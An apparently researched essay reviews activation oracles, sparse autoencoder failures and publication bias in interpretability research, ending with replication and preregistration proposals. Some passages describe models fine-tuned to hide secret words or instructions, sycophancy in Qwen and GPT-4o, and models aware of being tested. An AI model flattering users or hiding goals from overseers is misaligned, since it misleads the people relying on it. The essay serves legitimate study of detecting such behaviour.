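An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. A researcher can extract activations and ask, for example, "What is the secret word?" instead of building a separate probe for each property. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) built on earlier work on narrower tasks to develop general-purpose versions.

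The oracle is usually a fine-tuned copy of the model under study. Its prompt contains a question and some placeholder tokens. At each placeholder, the researcher adds an activation $v$ from the other model to the oracle's own activation $h$:

$$h' = h + \lVert h\rVert\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}.$$

The scaling gives the added vector the same length as $h$. Training used about a million examples, including questions about a model's instructions, yes-or-no classifications and many exercises in predicting the words before or after an activation.

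The main tests used models fine-tuned to have a secret or a bad habit. In one test, 20 models hinted at a secret word without saying it. The oracles identified the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best existing interpretability tool. In another, they identified hidden instructions 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best such tool, although a prompting-only method did better. The oracles matched or beat the best other method on three of four tasks.

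The inventors, Karvonen and colleagues, wrote that their oracles often guessed wrongly and weren't trained to express uncertainty. Anthropic, where several of the researchers worked, warned in its summary that oracles might "confabulate plausible guesses". Nobody had yet measured how serious this problem would be on models without an implanted secret.

### What happened on ordinary models

In March 2026, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda reported tests of the published oracles in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*. Most of the tests used Qwen 3 32B, an openly available language model that writes out its reasoning. When they questioned an oracle at 77 points in 33 varied pieces of reasoning, another language model judged 49.4% of the answers vague or generic. A typical answer was that the model under study was uncertain about its calculations, which would fit many mathematics problems.

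The oracle's specific answers were often wrong. For example, while the model was processing a puzzle about ice cubes in a frying pan, the oracle's answer was that the model was considering how many eggs two hens had laid.

Correct answers were hard to interpret because the oracle had learned in training to reconstruct nearby words from activations, a problem the team calls text inversion. If the preceding text mentions modular arithmetic and the oracle says that the model is unsure about modular arithmetic, the oracle may have recovered only the words. A language model could give the same answer by reading the text, without access to activations.

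Jakkli and colleagues therefore designed three tasks where recovering the text wouldn't help. In the simplest, the oracle had to predict the answer to an arithmetic problem before the model wrote it. The oracle repeatedly gave "10" or "12", even when the true answers were 138 and −8,369. The team didn't check whether the right number was among the oracle's next most likely answers.

Another task was to detect sycophancy, which here means changing an answer to suit the user. The team found prompts on which a hint about the user's preference reliably changed Qwen's choice, though its written reasoning never mentioned the hint. The test set contained 10 prompts with the hint and 10 without. The post's summary gives an AUC of about 0.55 for detecting sycophancy, but its main text gives 0.60 when the oracle was given the whole response, and 0.55 for the separate question of which answer the model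 was about to choose.

Neither figure is precise. If each of the 20 prompts supplied one response, the 95% confidence interval around 0.60 would be about 0.35 to 0.85. The comparison with a linear probe, which scored 0.77, is also weak because the team tested the probe on its training data. The probe may have memorised those examples, so its score doesn't show that the activations contained a usable sign of sycophancy.

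The third task was the most carefully controlled. The team wrote 25 pairs of puzzles, one complete and one with a necessary fact missing, and found 54 neutral phrases in the model's reasoning, such as "That means we only need to". They then inserted the phrases from the complete puzzles into the reasoning about the incomplete ones. This gave the oracle activations from identical words in different situations:

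| Puzzle | Words at the tested point | Oracle said information was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Model's own | 59% |
| Incomplete | Model's own | 78% |
| Incomplete | Copied from the complete puzzle's reasoning | 57% |

If the oracle had detected the model's confusion, the last figure should have been close to 78%. Instead, the oracle gave the same verdict on 53 of the 54 matched phrases and never correctly named the missing fact. This strongly suggests that its verdicts depended on the words. The oracle may not have missed any available information, though, because a neutral phrase's activations may contain little trace of a missing fact. A probe tested on new puzzles could have settled this, but the team reported none for the task.

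### Where the oracles showed some signal

The oracles did better at explaining why a model was about to reconsider its reasoning. Jakkli and colleagues examined 2,300 such moments and found that about 10% of the oracle's answers were specific and correct. After they removed cases that a language model could answer from the preceding text, about 5% remained. A language model that saw only the few words at the tested point answered none of 181 cases correctly.

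A follow-up experiment made even this success doubtful. The team changed the earlier reasoning so that the model reconsidered for a different reason, but left the words at the tested point unchanged. The oracle updated its answer correctly in 8 of 15 cases, and in all 8 it repeated a keyword from just before that point.

The oracle chose the correct reason out of four 66% of the time, compared with 47% for a language model given the same words. There were only 15 questions, so the difference is about three answers. The oracle also did better than the language model at predicting neighbouring words, a task similar to the oracle's training.

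The oracle's most striking success was detecting steering. The team added a "pirate" vector to a model's activations, too weak to noticeably change the model's text. The oracle mentioned the sea and a taste for adventure, while a language model reading the text reported nothing unusual.

Narrow fine-tuning may help explain Karvonen and colleagues' original results. Earlier research suggests that it can add a strong, constant direction to a model's activations, much as steering does. An oracle could then do well on a model with an implanted secret but poorly on an ordinary one. The researchers had tried to reduce this effect by mixing large amounts of ordinary conversation into the fine-tuning data, so it may not account for all their success.

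The researchers also asked whether Qwen was withholding facts about three politically sensitive topics in China. The oracle detected censorship in five of nine attempts with activations and seven of nine without them. The oracle was a fine-tuned copy of Qwen, so it already contained the facts, and fine-tuning seemed to have made it more likely to state them. If the researchers had not also tested the oracle without activations, the five detections could have looked like a success.

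Jakkli and colleagues called their findings a "meaningful negative update" on the usefulness of current oracles, but said they might have used or evaluated the oracles wrongly. A later version at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, has a narrower title and limits its conclusion to the released oracles as general-purpose safety tools. It reports that the oracles performed at or near chance on the three controlled tasks, says the problems look fixable, and recommends that future evaluations control for text inversion and include a test without activations.

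### Attempts to build better oracles

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, tried to fix the problems. Adam Karvonen, who led the original work, and Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the critical post, were co-authors.

The biggest improvement came from new training questions. A language model split a piece of the target model's reasoning in two and wrote a question about the second part that would be hard to answer from the text of the first. The researchers also trained on text the target model had written, supplied activations from five neighbouring layers instead of one, and doubled the strength of the added activation.

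The team tested the new oracles on AObench, a benchmark they built partly from tasks by Jakkli and colleagues. The average score rose from 0.244 to 0.435, where zero is chance level, and the new questions alone raised it to 0.310. The score for specific answers rose from 0.076 to 0.205, which is still low. The team called the gains in capability marginal and the gains in ease of use substantial. Because the same people designed the training and the benchmark, tests by others would be more convincing.

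Oracles trained for particular tasks consistently matched linear probes but never clearly beat them. The researchers also briefly tested a model that received the preceding text instead of the activations, and it performed about as well as the oracle. They were too unsure of this result to treat it as strong evidence and mentioned it only in a footnote. It deserves a proper test. If the result holds, oracles would add little to monitoring that reads the text, though they could still help researchers study what an activation contains.

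*Building Better Activation Oracles* reports oracles that read several layers differently in its conference abstract and its full paper. The abstract lists them among its preliminary negative results and says they reduced the training loss without much improving performance on later tests. The full paper attributes a gain of about 0.05 on AObench to reading five layers.

Bauer and colleagues also dispute the earlier result on sycophancy. They found that Qwen's oracles tend to answer "No" to any yes-or-no question. On a similar task, the original oracle's accuracy was 0.50, but its AUC was 0.83 when they used the difference between its scores for "Yes" and "No". The paper says the bias toward "No" largely explains the near-chance result, whereas the forum version of *Building Better Activation Oracles* calls it only part of the problem.

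The more cautious wording seems better justified. Jakkli and colleagues reported an AUC, and a fixed preference for "No" doesn't lower an AUC calculated from the underlying scores. That preference could explain the result if they used the bare answers instead, since an oracle that always says "No" would then get 0.5. The small test set is another possible explanation, because 0.83 falls within the rough interval around 0.60. Either way, the sycophancy result is now much weaker evidence against oracles than the experiment with identical words.

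Researchers have continued to use activation oracles. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes oracles trained on models with a secret word, and its forum version reports that such an oracle could find the word and still not reveal it. A wrong answer therefore doesn't always mean that the oracle failed to read the activations. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (November 2026) uses an oracle trained by the original recipe to check whether a model believes it is being tested. It compares the oracle's scores for the two possible answers and presents the options in both orders, which reduces the effect of a preference for one reply.

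### Delays and outlets

The time between a claim and the report of its failure ranged from about four years to three months:

| Method | Delay | Who reported the failure | Where it first appeared | Later practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | About 4 years | Outsiders, mostly at Google Brain | Preprint, 2018 | Some new methods report the randomisation test |
| Reading BERT neurons from top sentences | None, found before publication | The researchers who made the pilot finding | Preprint, 2021 | Some studies use several kinds of text, but the practice continues |
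| Using causal tracing to choose where to edit | About 11 months | Outsiders, at Google and a university | Preprint, 2023 | Related tracing methods remain in use |
| Activation oracles | 3 months | Outsiders in a research training programme | Forum post, 2026 | Inventor and critic worked on a repair, and use continues |

These four cases were chosen because they are well documented, so they can't show that the field is getting faster at finding failures. The delays also aren't directly comparable. Adebayo and colleagues had to devise a new kind of test, whereas Jakkli and colleagues could download the trained oracles and query them. The BERT researchers had no published claim to correct, but people had been interpreting neurons from the examples that activated them most strongly for several years.

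The forum post described the oracles' problems about four months before ICML, which ran from 6 to 11 July 2026 according to SAIL's *ICML 2026* (2026), a list of papers from Stanford's AI laboratory. The original *Activation Oracles* paper was also on the programme, so readers of the conference papers could find the claim and the criticism in the same place.

Inventors and critics seem to have been on good terms in at least two cases. Hase and colleagues thanked two of ROME's inventors for helpful discussions, and Karvonen helped to improve the oracles after the critical post. These cases suggest that criticising a popular tool does not always make enemies, but researchers who feared a worse reception may never have published.

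Several of these reports also share authors. Been Kim of Google co-wrote both the saliency and the editing papers, and Nanda and Rajamanoharan worked on both the oracle post and Google DeepMind's negative results on autoencoders. The number of published failures may therefore depend partly on which methods a small group of experienced researchers decides to test.

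## Whether the interpretability literature is biased towards success

The argument that publication bias has misled interpretability research has four premises:

1. Many attempts to use an interpretability method fail.
2. Researchers publish failures less often than successes.
3. Researchers and funders judge methods by the published results.
4. They don't correct for the results that are missing.

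If all four claims are true, the field will overrate its tools and put too much work into them. The evidence that many attempts fail is fairly good. The evidence for the other three claims is weaker, and some of it suggests that researchers ran too few tests, which would mislead readers even if every result were public.

### Attempts that fail

Nobody has measured how often interpretability projects fail, but researchers who compare tools carefully report many failures. Nanda explained his loss of confidence in sparse autoencoders by listing failed attempts to use them for detecting harmful intent, probing under other difficult conditions and removing knowledge. Nine prominent comparisons of autoencoders with simpler methods appeared between October 2024 and May 2026. The simpler method performed better in four, the autoencoder performed better in one, and four were even or mixed. These nine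 are not a random sample, so the proportions can't be applied to the whole field.

Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, found similar problems with older tools. He and his colleagues hid triggers in an image classifier, then asked people to pick the right trigger from a list using the output of nine tools that might reveal it. Even with the better tools, people chose correctly less than half the time on average.

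The failure rate also depends on which tasks researchers choose. Marks complained that researchers showed "bad judgement" by choosing practical tasks on which interpretability had little realistic chance of an advantage, so better-chosen tasks might produce fewer failures.

### Untested or unreported

When Kantamneni, Engels and their co-authors released *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* in February 2025, they knew of only two studies in which autoencoders had failed to help on a downstream task. They called this surprisingly few. In one, Farrell and colleagues tried to remove dangerous knowledge, and in the other, Chaudhary and Geiger compared latents with neurons on facts about geography. The paper also cited three studies in which autoencoders had helped, and two more with some positive results for autoencoder probes.

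Five published successes and two published failures could mean that researchers ran few tests, or that they ran many and left most of the failures unpublished. If they published everything, they ran seven tests. If they published every success but only one failure in five, they ran 15 tests, ten of which failed. If they published only one failure in 20, they ran 45 tests, 40 of which failed.

The count had left out *AxBench*, a January 2025 paper in which prompting steered models much better than autoencoders did. With that paper, the new probing study and Google DeepMind's March report, the number of known failures had risen from two to at least five by the end of March.

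All three of those studies were new experiments, not old unpublished results, so their release is not strong evidence that researchers had been hiding failures. The probing study, for example, had grown out of a two-week sprint only a few months earlier. The quick succession of the three studies mainly shows that failures were easy to find once people looked. Two of the studies also share authors, so the three are not fully independent.

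The probing team's explanation also points to a lack of tests. According to *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, autoencoders had been the field's hot topic for a year and a half, but relatively few studies had rigorously compared them with standard baselines, and most had used proxy metrics.

Some results did go largely unreported. For example, the 2023 comparison of linear probes with simpler alternatives ended up as one figure in a longer paper. The same bias can also prevent tests from being run, since a researcher who suspects that a tool will perform worse than a baseline has a reason not to compare them. Readers are then just as misinformed, but there is no unpublished result to release.

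### Chosen examples and missing benchmarks

Casper criticised the lack of tests in 2023, before most of the work on autoencoders. He found only four papers with "interpretability" in their titles at the 2021 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and judged that none had tested its method on anything of practical value. He also objected that researchers usually invent their own evaluation for each paper, which lets them choose one that favours their method.

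In an interview that year with Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI safety research, Casper said tools useful for finding and fixing problems in models were "the exception a bit more than the rule". He thought this was partly to be expected in a young field. But he wanted more benchmarks and real applications, because otherwise researchers could explore networks for years without knowing whether they were making progress.

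A much larger survey found a similar gap in explainable AI, a broader field that includes saliency maps. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) searched 18,254 papers and found only 128 (0.7%) that included any kind of test with people. The search relied on keywords, so it may have missed tests that papers described in other words. Even if it missed nine out of ten papers with such tests, about 93% of all the papers would have had none.

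Casper also complained about cherry-picked examples. An influential 2017 paper on feature visualisation, which creates images that strongly activate a chosen neuron, opened with images that were easy to recognise. Casper found that typical images from the deep layers of such networks were much harder to describe. He accepted that good examples help readers, and admitted to putting his own best ones first, but he objected to papers that build their whole argument on them. He argued that such papers encourage methods that look impressive at their best, whereas safety work needs methods that are reliable on average or in the worst case.

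Selective reporting of neurons is easier to demonstrate than publication bias, because anyone with access to the network can compare the published neurons with randomly chosen ones.

Researchers have since built several of the benchmarks Casper wanted, including *SAEBench* and *AxBench* for autoencoders and AObench for activation oracles. These benchmarks have produced disappointing scores, as one would expect if the main problem had been a lack of tests.

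### No count of successes and failures

No published audit appears to count how many interpretability papers report successes and how many report failures. The closest is a pilot study of how papers word their claims. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) used language models to classify 186 claims from 50 papers, comparing the causal conclusion that each method could support with the one that the wording implied. For example, a linear probe can show that information about sentiment is readable from the activations, but saying that the model "encodes" sentiment implies more.

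Joshi and colleagues found that 53.5% of the claims were worded more strongly than the method allowed (95% confidence interval 44% to 63%). This fell to 47% when they stopped counting conventional phrases such as "the circuit", and to 42% when the same language model repeated the work through an automated pipeline. They warn that the figure doesn't show that the findings are unreliable. The figure also doesn't measure publication bias, because a negative result can be overstated as easily as a positive one.

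Only five of the 50 papers in the study were mainly evaluations or benchmarks, compared with 16 that searched for circuits, which may suggest that testing gets less attention. The team also looked for replications of each claim in later papers, code repositories, forum posts and the original researchers' retrospectives. A count of successes and failures could start from records like these.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) is a smaller audit of whether ten papers stated the assumptions behind their causal claims. It also does not report how often methods succeed.

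Any audit would first have to decide what counts as a success for interpretability. When a linear probe beats an autoencoder, Smith and colleagues treat the result as a failure for autoencoders but good news about probes. Marks doesn't count a probe as interpretability if researchers use it only as a classifier and ignore the direction it finds, so on his view the same result would be a failure for the whole field.

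A high share of positive papers would also be hard to interpret. Lee cites a study by Fanelli of more than 4,600 papers from many disciplines, in which the share with positive results peaked at 88.6% in 2005. If 90% of interpretability papers were positive, the share would be similar to that in the rest of science.

Acceptances at leading conferences are also weak evidence against a bias towards success. ICML accepted *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* and *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, so negative papers can get in. But the argument for bias only requires that failures appear less often than successes, and nobody has published acceptance rates for the two.

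### Who misses the missing results

Readers can partly correct for unpublished failures if they know roughly how many people have tried a method. Smith and colleagues did this when they treated how few successes there were, despite so much work, as evidence against autoencoders. People at the large laboratories have a good idea of who has tried what, but most other readers don't.

Informal talk creates the same divide. Marks admitted to leaving his thoughts on promising applications in "cranky google doc comments and slack messages". Even public comments are easy to miss. Lan and colleagues describe a LessWrong comment in which a researcher used a different method to test the well-known circuit for completing sentences about John and Mary, and found that it recovered only a fraction of the effect the original score had suggested. Someone who read only the original paper would think the explanation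 is more complete than it is.

Researchers in neighbouring fields may miss these conversations, as newcomers do. Casper has criticised interpretability researchers in AI safety for working apart from the wider field and renaming problems others had already studied.

General readers hear about the most famous failures. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *The Story So Far* explains that attempts to use maps of a model's concepts for practical work generally failed to beat simpler methods. But a tool must be famous before its failure is worth explaining to the public. If three groups quietly abandon a lesser-known method, even specialists may see only the paper that introduced it.

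Whether funders rely on published results is less clear. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) say that support for the field should depend on its track record, not mainly on the sentiments of Anthropic's leaders and the grantmakers associated with them. If sentiment drives funding, publishing more failures would affect funding less than the argument from publication bias implies. Hendrycks and Hiscott give no evidence of how grantmakers decide what to fund.

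The field may also have over-invested in autoencoders for reasons unrelated to unpublished results. Smith and colleagues thought heavy investment made most sense while it seemed possible that autoencoders would transform the rest of interpretability. When that came to seem unlikely, they concluded that the field was probably doing too much of this work. A large investment in an uncertain tool can be reasonable at first and look excessive later, even if every result is public. Smith and colleagues also decided to do less of this work themselves after new experiments, an example of researchers correcting a belief by testing it.

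### Successes that sceptics overlook

*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Christopher Potts, 2025) argues that critics overlook real achievements. In 2013, for example, Zeiler and Fergus used a new method for tracing an image classifier's decisions to build one of the best classifiers of its time. Later, the discovery of induction heads, which help a model continue patterns from earlier in a text, contributed to new designs such as H3. Potts says one could make "a very long list" of such achievements.

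Potts co-wrote *AxBench*, so he is not a natural defender of weak methods. His examples refute Hendrycks and Hiscott's claim that the returns from interpretability have been "roughly nonexistent". But a list of successes can't establish a success rate, because the list could look the same if researchers had hidden all their failures. His comparison with neural networks and number theory, which people once dismissed as irrelevant, has the same problem because it leaves out dismissed fields that never recovered.

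Most of Potts's examples are also improvements to models. He conceded in August 2025 that he still had no success story on safety. When the language model GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people noticed from its behaviour and fixed it by changing its training and instructions. As far as the public knows, no interpretability tool gave a warning. Google DeepMind's probes for detecting cyberattack requests, which it described in 2026, are a better candidate for a success, if one counts probes as interpretability.

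Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that researchers have drawn too broad a lesson from the failures of sparse autoencoders. In the failed tests, someone had already chosen a concept to detect, steer towards or remove. The successes they cite came from searches for concepts that nobody had specified, such as what makes readers click on a headline or what a language model represents while it adds two numbers.

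The distinction is useful, but it doesn't perfectly separate successes from failures. Searching for a model's hidden objective is also a search for something unknown, and Marks found that semantic search, which doesn't look inside the model, was a good baseline. Discovery is also harder to score than detection, so a tool's failures are less likely to be visible. Movva also led the research on headlines, one of the paper's two main examples of success.

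### When failures are easier to publish

The literature could also be biased towards failure. Once a method is out of fashion, a dramatic failure confirms what people already suspect and makes a clear story, while a small improvement may interest nobody. In the earlier example, if researchers instead published only results at least 0.02 AUC below the baseline, a tool that was equal to the baseline would appear about 0.03 worse.

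There is no direct evidence that reviewers or researchers in interpretability behave this way. But attitudes did change, and by August 2025 Potts was used to reactions ranging from scepticism to dismissal. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* opens by citing a growing number of negative results.

A test's setup can also produce a striking failure. Jørgensen and Hansen looked for such problems in *AxBench*. They say it chose one steering strength from a small sample, used it for every latent, and tested only autoencoders that already had published descriptions. The language model that graded the results also sometimes gave no credit for text that clearly matched the intended topic.

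Not all of these suspicions explained the poor scores. Autoencoders with fewer active latents steered about equally well, and a small trial with students found no clear sign that the automatic grader favoured one steering method over another. Poor descriptions seem to have mattered most, but the claim in *AxBench*'s title, that even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders, isn't limited to the descriptions it used.

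The near-chance result for activation oracles on sycophancy, which Bauer and colleagues later disputed, may be another example.

People can also exaggerate failures when they describe others' research. Hendrycks and Hiscott write that Google DeepMind was giving mechanistic interpretability a lower priority, but its announcement was about fundamental research on autoencoders. They also say that saliency maps barely changed when researchers randomised layers of a network, but Adebayo and colleagues had found this only for some kinds of map. Hendrycks helped to develop representation engineering, a rival approach that their article recommends.

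A preference for striking failures may not last, because once most researchers expect a tool to fail, a success is more surprising than another failure. Arad and colleagues called their paper *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, and Jørgensen and Hansen wrote in their title that autoencoders can "actually" outperform simple baselines, although prompting still beat them. Whether the field favors failures or successes, modest results may be the most likely to go missing, such as a tool performing slightly better or worse than its baseline.

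### Telling the two biases apart

The two biases would leave different traces:

| Observation | Bias towards successes | Bias towards striking failures |
|---|---|---|
| Projects that never lead to a publication | Mostly failures | Mostly modest successes and narrow defeats |
| Repeating published successes with better baselines | The advantage usually shrinks | The advantage usually holds |
| Repeating published failures with better tuning | The failure usually holds | The gap usually narrows |
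| Small studies compared with large ones | Small studies report larger advantages | Small studies report larger defeats |

So far, retesting has weakened both positive and negative results. The advantage of autoencoder probes shrank when researchers improved the baselines, and the disadvantage of autoencoders at steering shrank when researchers chose better latents. The literature could have been biased towards success at some times and towards failure at others. But researchers tend to retest results they doubt, and a retest that confirms the original result may go unpublished.

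A better test would follow every project in a fellowship cohort. MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers, would suit this well because it produced both the probing study that became an ICML paper and the 2023 comparison that ended up as one figure. The organisers would record each project's question and planned baseline at the start. After about two years, someone would interview the fellows about what they found and check whether each result had become a paper, a forum post, part of another project or nothing. People who didn't know what had become of each result would judge whether it was a success, and by how much. The same records would show how many projects had compared a tool with a baseline, which would distinguish tests that were never run from tests that were run but not reported.

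Suppose a cohort had 40 successes and 60 failures, and that fellows published 80% of the successes and 40% of the failures. The 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about 22 to 58 percentage points, so one cohort would be enough to detect a large bias. If they instead published 70% of the failures, the interval would include zero, so detecting a mild bias would take several cohorts. Following cohorts from different years would also show whether the bias reversed as a method became less popular.

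Fellows are mostly junior and work on short projects, so the results might not apply to company labs. The organisers would also need to keep the original project descriptions, because a fellow whose first idea fails may switch to another after a few weeks. A list compiled at the end would include only the second idea.

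## Ways to get failures reported

Most failed studies are never submitted, so a new outlet helps only if researchers expect the write-up to be worth their time. Some conference organisers have recently set up outlets with this in mind. Other proposals would have researchers commit to publishing before they know the result, or make it easier to check work that is already public.

### Outlets for replications and failures

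The BlackboxNLP workshop's special track took papers of up to six pages that reproduced an established interpretability result and tested it further, for instance on new models or with better statistics. BlackboxNLP's *Call for Papers* (2026) encouraged authors to compare results with random baselines and report effect sizes. The short format suits findings that are useful but rarely enough for a full-length paper, such as a probe doing as well on an untrained network as on a trained one.

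The workshop also held a reproducibility challenge, in which BlackboxNLP (2026) invited people to revisit published papers under four themes:

- baselines, by tuning the old ones harder or adding trivial and newer ones
- ablation, by removing parts of a method to find out which ones produce the gains
- generalisability, by trying the method on other models, tasks or software
- evaluation, by adding human judges or different metrics

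The organisers welcomed negative results under every theme, "as valuable evidence about the boundary conditions of claims", and said the aim was to enrich earlier work, not to question its validity. The second statement may reassure a junior researcher nervous about contradicting senior colleagues, but it could also discourage someone from saying plainly that a finding is wrong.

The track and the challenge both start from published results, so they don't help researchers report a new detector that does worse than a linear probe. Those researchers could have sent the workshop a two-page abstract on work in progress, but it leaves these abstracts out of its proceedings, where later researchers would look for them. The workshop took place in Budapest in late October 2026, too recently to have changed what people write up.

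The 2025 NeurIPS workshop on mechanistic interpretability invited replications and critiques, and refused papers that left out major limitations. Refusing those papers discourages selective reporting in submitted work, but doesn't lead people to submit papers they would otherwise have held back.

In 2026 NeurIPS made the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge (MLRC), an annual event since 2018, one of its official tracks. According to NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* (2026), the track accepts confirmations, partial replications and failures to reproduce. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* must first accept a paper, and the MLRC committee then checks only whether it fits the track. The original claim must have appeared in a leading conference or journal since 2025. This rule excludes claims made only in forum posts or on company sites, where much interpretability work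 appears.

MLRC (2026) lists 16 accepted papers, which their authors will present in Sydney on 10 December. At least four reproduce interpretability research. Two of these examine the same paper on bilinear MLPs, which are network layers whose weights researchers can analyse directly. One of the two won an Outstanding Paper Award. The other two reproductions concern CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and one of them re-examines a study of sparse autoencoders. An award at one of the field's largest conferences is an incentive to do work that usually earns little credit. But the track also accepts successful replications, so the number of papers doesn't show how many replications failed.

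A new journal for AI alignment research will do less to get failed experiments reported, at least at first. Its editors chose to start with mainly theoretical work and, when they announced the journal, had no plans to publish replications of experiments. A reader asked whether they would accept papers based on the experimental design instead of the results. One of the organisers thought this was a low priority because theoretical work is less prone to publication bias, but was interested in hearing whether that bias is a serious problem in the alignment literature.

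### Committing before the result

In a registered report, the journal accepts the study plan in advance, so a disappointing result can't prevent publication. The format already exists for replications in general. *Submissions*, the author guide for the journal Replication Research, offers registered reports and lets authors who reanalyse existing data ask for reviewers who don't see the results.

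*Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments*, by Aaron Scher, considers a database where researchers would enter their plans, ideally linked to a journal that guaranteed to publish the outcome. The guarantee would remove the fear of rejection. The database would also give the field a list of the studies people started, which it now lacks, so that anyone could count how many were never published.

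Scher's post discusses the drawbacks at greater length. A failure by an incompetent team is almost no evidence against a method, so somebody would have to review the quality of each project, and the people best able to do so may have better uses for their time. Private research would stay out of the database. Researchers who found something dangerous might have to either publish it or reveal by their silence that they had found it. The database would also need many researchers to join before it was much use to any of them.

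Scher concludes that the idea probably isn't worth its cost and suggests two cheaper ones. Well-known researchers could publicly encourage others to publish negative results, and funders could offer small grants for writing them up. The grants seem promising because most failures are lost at the write-up stage, which the grants would pay for.

Researchers can also register a plan on their own. Before running the main experiment in *Explanation Multiplicity*, the researchers posted their plan to a public code repository, which recorded the time. Noël committed to predictions and a decision rule before looking at the data for a final experiment on sparse autoencoders. This takes almost no effort and makes HARKing much harder. But nobody has promised to publish the result, and if the team drops the project, few people will see the plan.

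### A registered comparison, step by step

Suppose a team wants to know whether a probe on a few autoencoder latents detects harmful requests better than an ordinary linear probe. Before training anything, the team could register this plan:

| Part of the plan | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Task | Detect 1,250 harmful requests in 25 kinds of disguise that are absent from the training data, 50 of each kind |
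| Score | Share of requests caught when each detector flags 1% of a separate set of harmless prompts |
| Baseline | The linear probe that does best on validation data, including versions that learn which tokens to read |
| Tuning budget | 40 settings for each method, including those the autoencoder's developers recommend |
| Smallest margin that matters | 5 percentage points |
| Stopping rule | Fix both detectors, then use the test data once |

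The task has to leave room for improvement. If the linear probe caught 97% of the requests, no other method could beat it by five points. The team should first test the linear probe on requests disguised in other ways, and register the comparison only if it catches, say, between 50% and 90% of them.

The number of requests follows from the margin. Both detectors see the same requests, so only those that exactly one of them catches affect the difference. If these make up a share $d$ of all requests and the margin is $m$, the number needed is about

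$$n = \frac{(1.96+1.28)^2\,d}{m^2}.$$

The 1.96 comes from the 95% confidence interval. The 1.28 gives the team a 90% chance of showing that the autoencoder lacks a five-point advantage if the two detectors are equally good. With $d$ at 15%, $n$ is about 630. However, requests with the same disguise tend to be easy or hard together. If the correlation within each kind of disguise is 0.02, groups of 50 requests raise the required $n$ by a factor of $1+49\times0.02=1.98$, to about 1,250.

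The confidence interval will then extend about three points either side of the measured difference, and the team can commit to what each outcome would mean:

| Measured advantage of the autoencoder | 95% interval | Registered verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 7 to 13 | Positive, since it is at least five points better |
| 4 points | 1 to 7 | Inconclusive |
| 1 point | −2 to 4 | Negative, since it is not five points better |

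Without a registered margin, the team could report the four-point result as a success because the interval excludes zero, and could leave out the one-point result as "no difference". Under the plan, the one-point result is an informative failure that the journal has committed to publishing.

The tuning budget stops either detector from winning just because it was tuned more, but trying the same number of settings for each doesn't guarantee equal effort. Fitting a linear probe takes minutes, while training an autoencoder can take far longer. The team might also limit computing time, or have someone who favours autoencoders tune one detector and a sceptic tune the other.

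The plan must also fix the layer, the method for choosing latents and every other choice that could change the answer. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, 73% of pairs of defensible analyses disagreed about a circuit. Fixing the metric lowered that share more than fixing any other single choice, but only to about 59%.

Testing repeatedly and stopping at a convenient moment would make a wrong verdict more likely. If the autoencoder's true advantage were exactly five points, using the test data once would produce a wrong verdict about 5% of the time. Checking five times at even intervals and stopping at the first clear verdict would raise that to about 14%. The plan should also say when the team may give up, because otherwise an abandoned project would still leave a gap in the record. For example, if no autoencoder setting beats a classifier that sees only the text, the team could stop early and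 publish that finding.

Even a successful comparison may hold only for one model. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) describes a large preregistered effect found while reproducing research on LeWorldModel, an AI system tested in a simulated environment. The researchers had used plenty of data and controlled for other explanations, but the effect disappeared when they ran the same trained network differently, and again when they used another trained copy. They published all three results. Registration ensured that readers saw the original finding, but the extra tests were needed to show how little it could support.

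Interpretability researchers often don't know what to measure until they have explored a model, so a rigid plan registered in advance would get in the way. Google DeepMind's team, for instance, discovered the question-mark problem in its harmful-request data partway through the project and rightly changed the data. A registered plan would have to allow such changes, provided that the team reported them. Researchers would do better to explore freely first and register only the final comparison on new data, although failures from the exploratory stage will still go unreported.

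### Checking published work

Lan and colleagues propose a website where people could keep reviewing interpretability research after publication. Researchers would post replications, negative results and partial experiments with their code, and others could comment or continue the work. Each contributor would have a public profile, like those on GitHub, that might help in job applications. The site would also record which claims depend on which others. If someone refuted an assumption, the site would mark the claims that depend on it as doubtful and alert the people following those claims.

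The discussion site that Lan and colleagues propose would suit results that are too small for a paper and now get lost in chat servers. It would give people some credit for posting them, but wouldn't provide the time needed to check a result. Some researchers may also fear that formal standards would restrict a young field. Lan and colleagues reply that guidelines should cover only minimal requirements and stay open to revision. They admit that the site depends on active users, whom they haven't yet found, but they see LessWrong as evidence that people will discuss results in this way. It might therefore be easier to start on LessWrong, with a page for each major claim that links to every attempt to test it.

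Second Look Research ran a summer fellowship for replicating AI safety experiments and plans to rerun some of them whenever a new model comes out, at a cost of up to about $5,000 each. If a rerun finds nothing unexpected, the group intends to say so on its website. Publication would then not depend on the result, at least for the experiments it chooses to repeat. So far these mostly concern models' behaviour and written reasoning, not interpretability tools.

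During the fellowship, the group ran into code that was incomplete, unavailable or set up differently from what the paper described. Writing up a replication could take longer than the engineering. People who try to replicate interpretability research face similar problems. Jacopin, who tried to reproduce Anthropic's finding about planned rhymes, notes that the original gave no steering strengths or baseline probabilities and showed its results in interactive figures without the underlying numbers. Jacopin had to work out the missing settings first.

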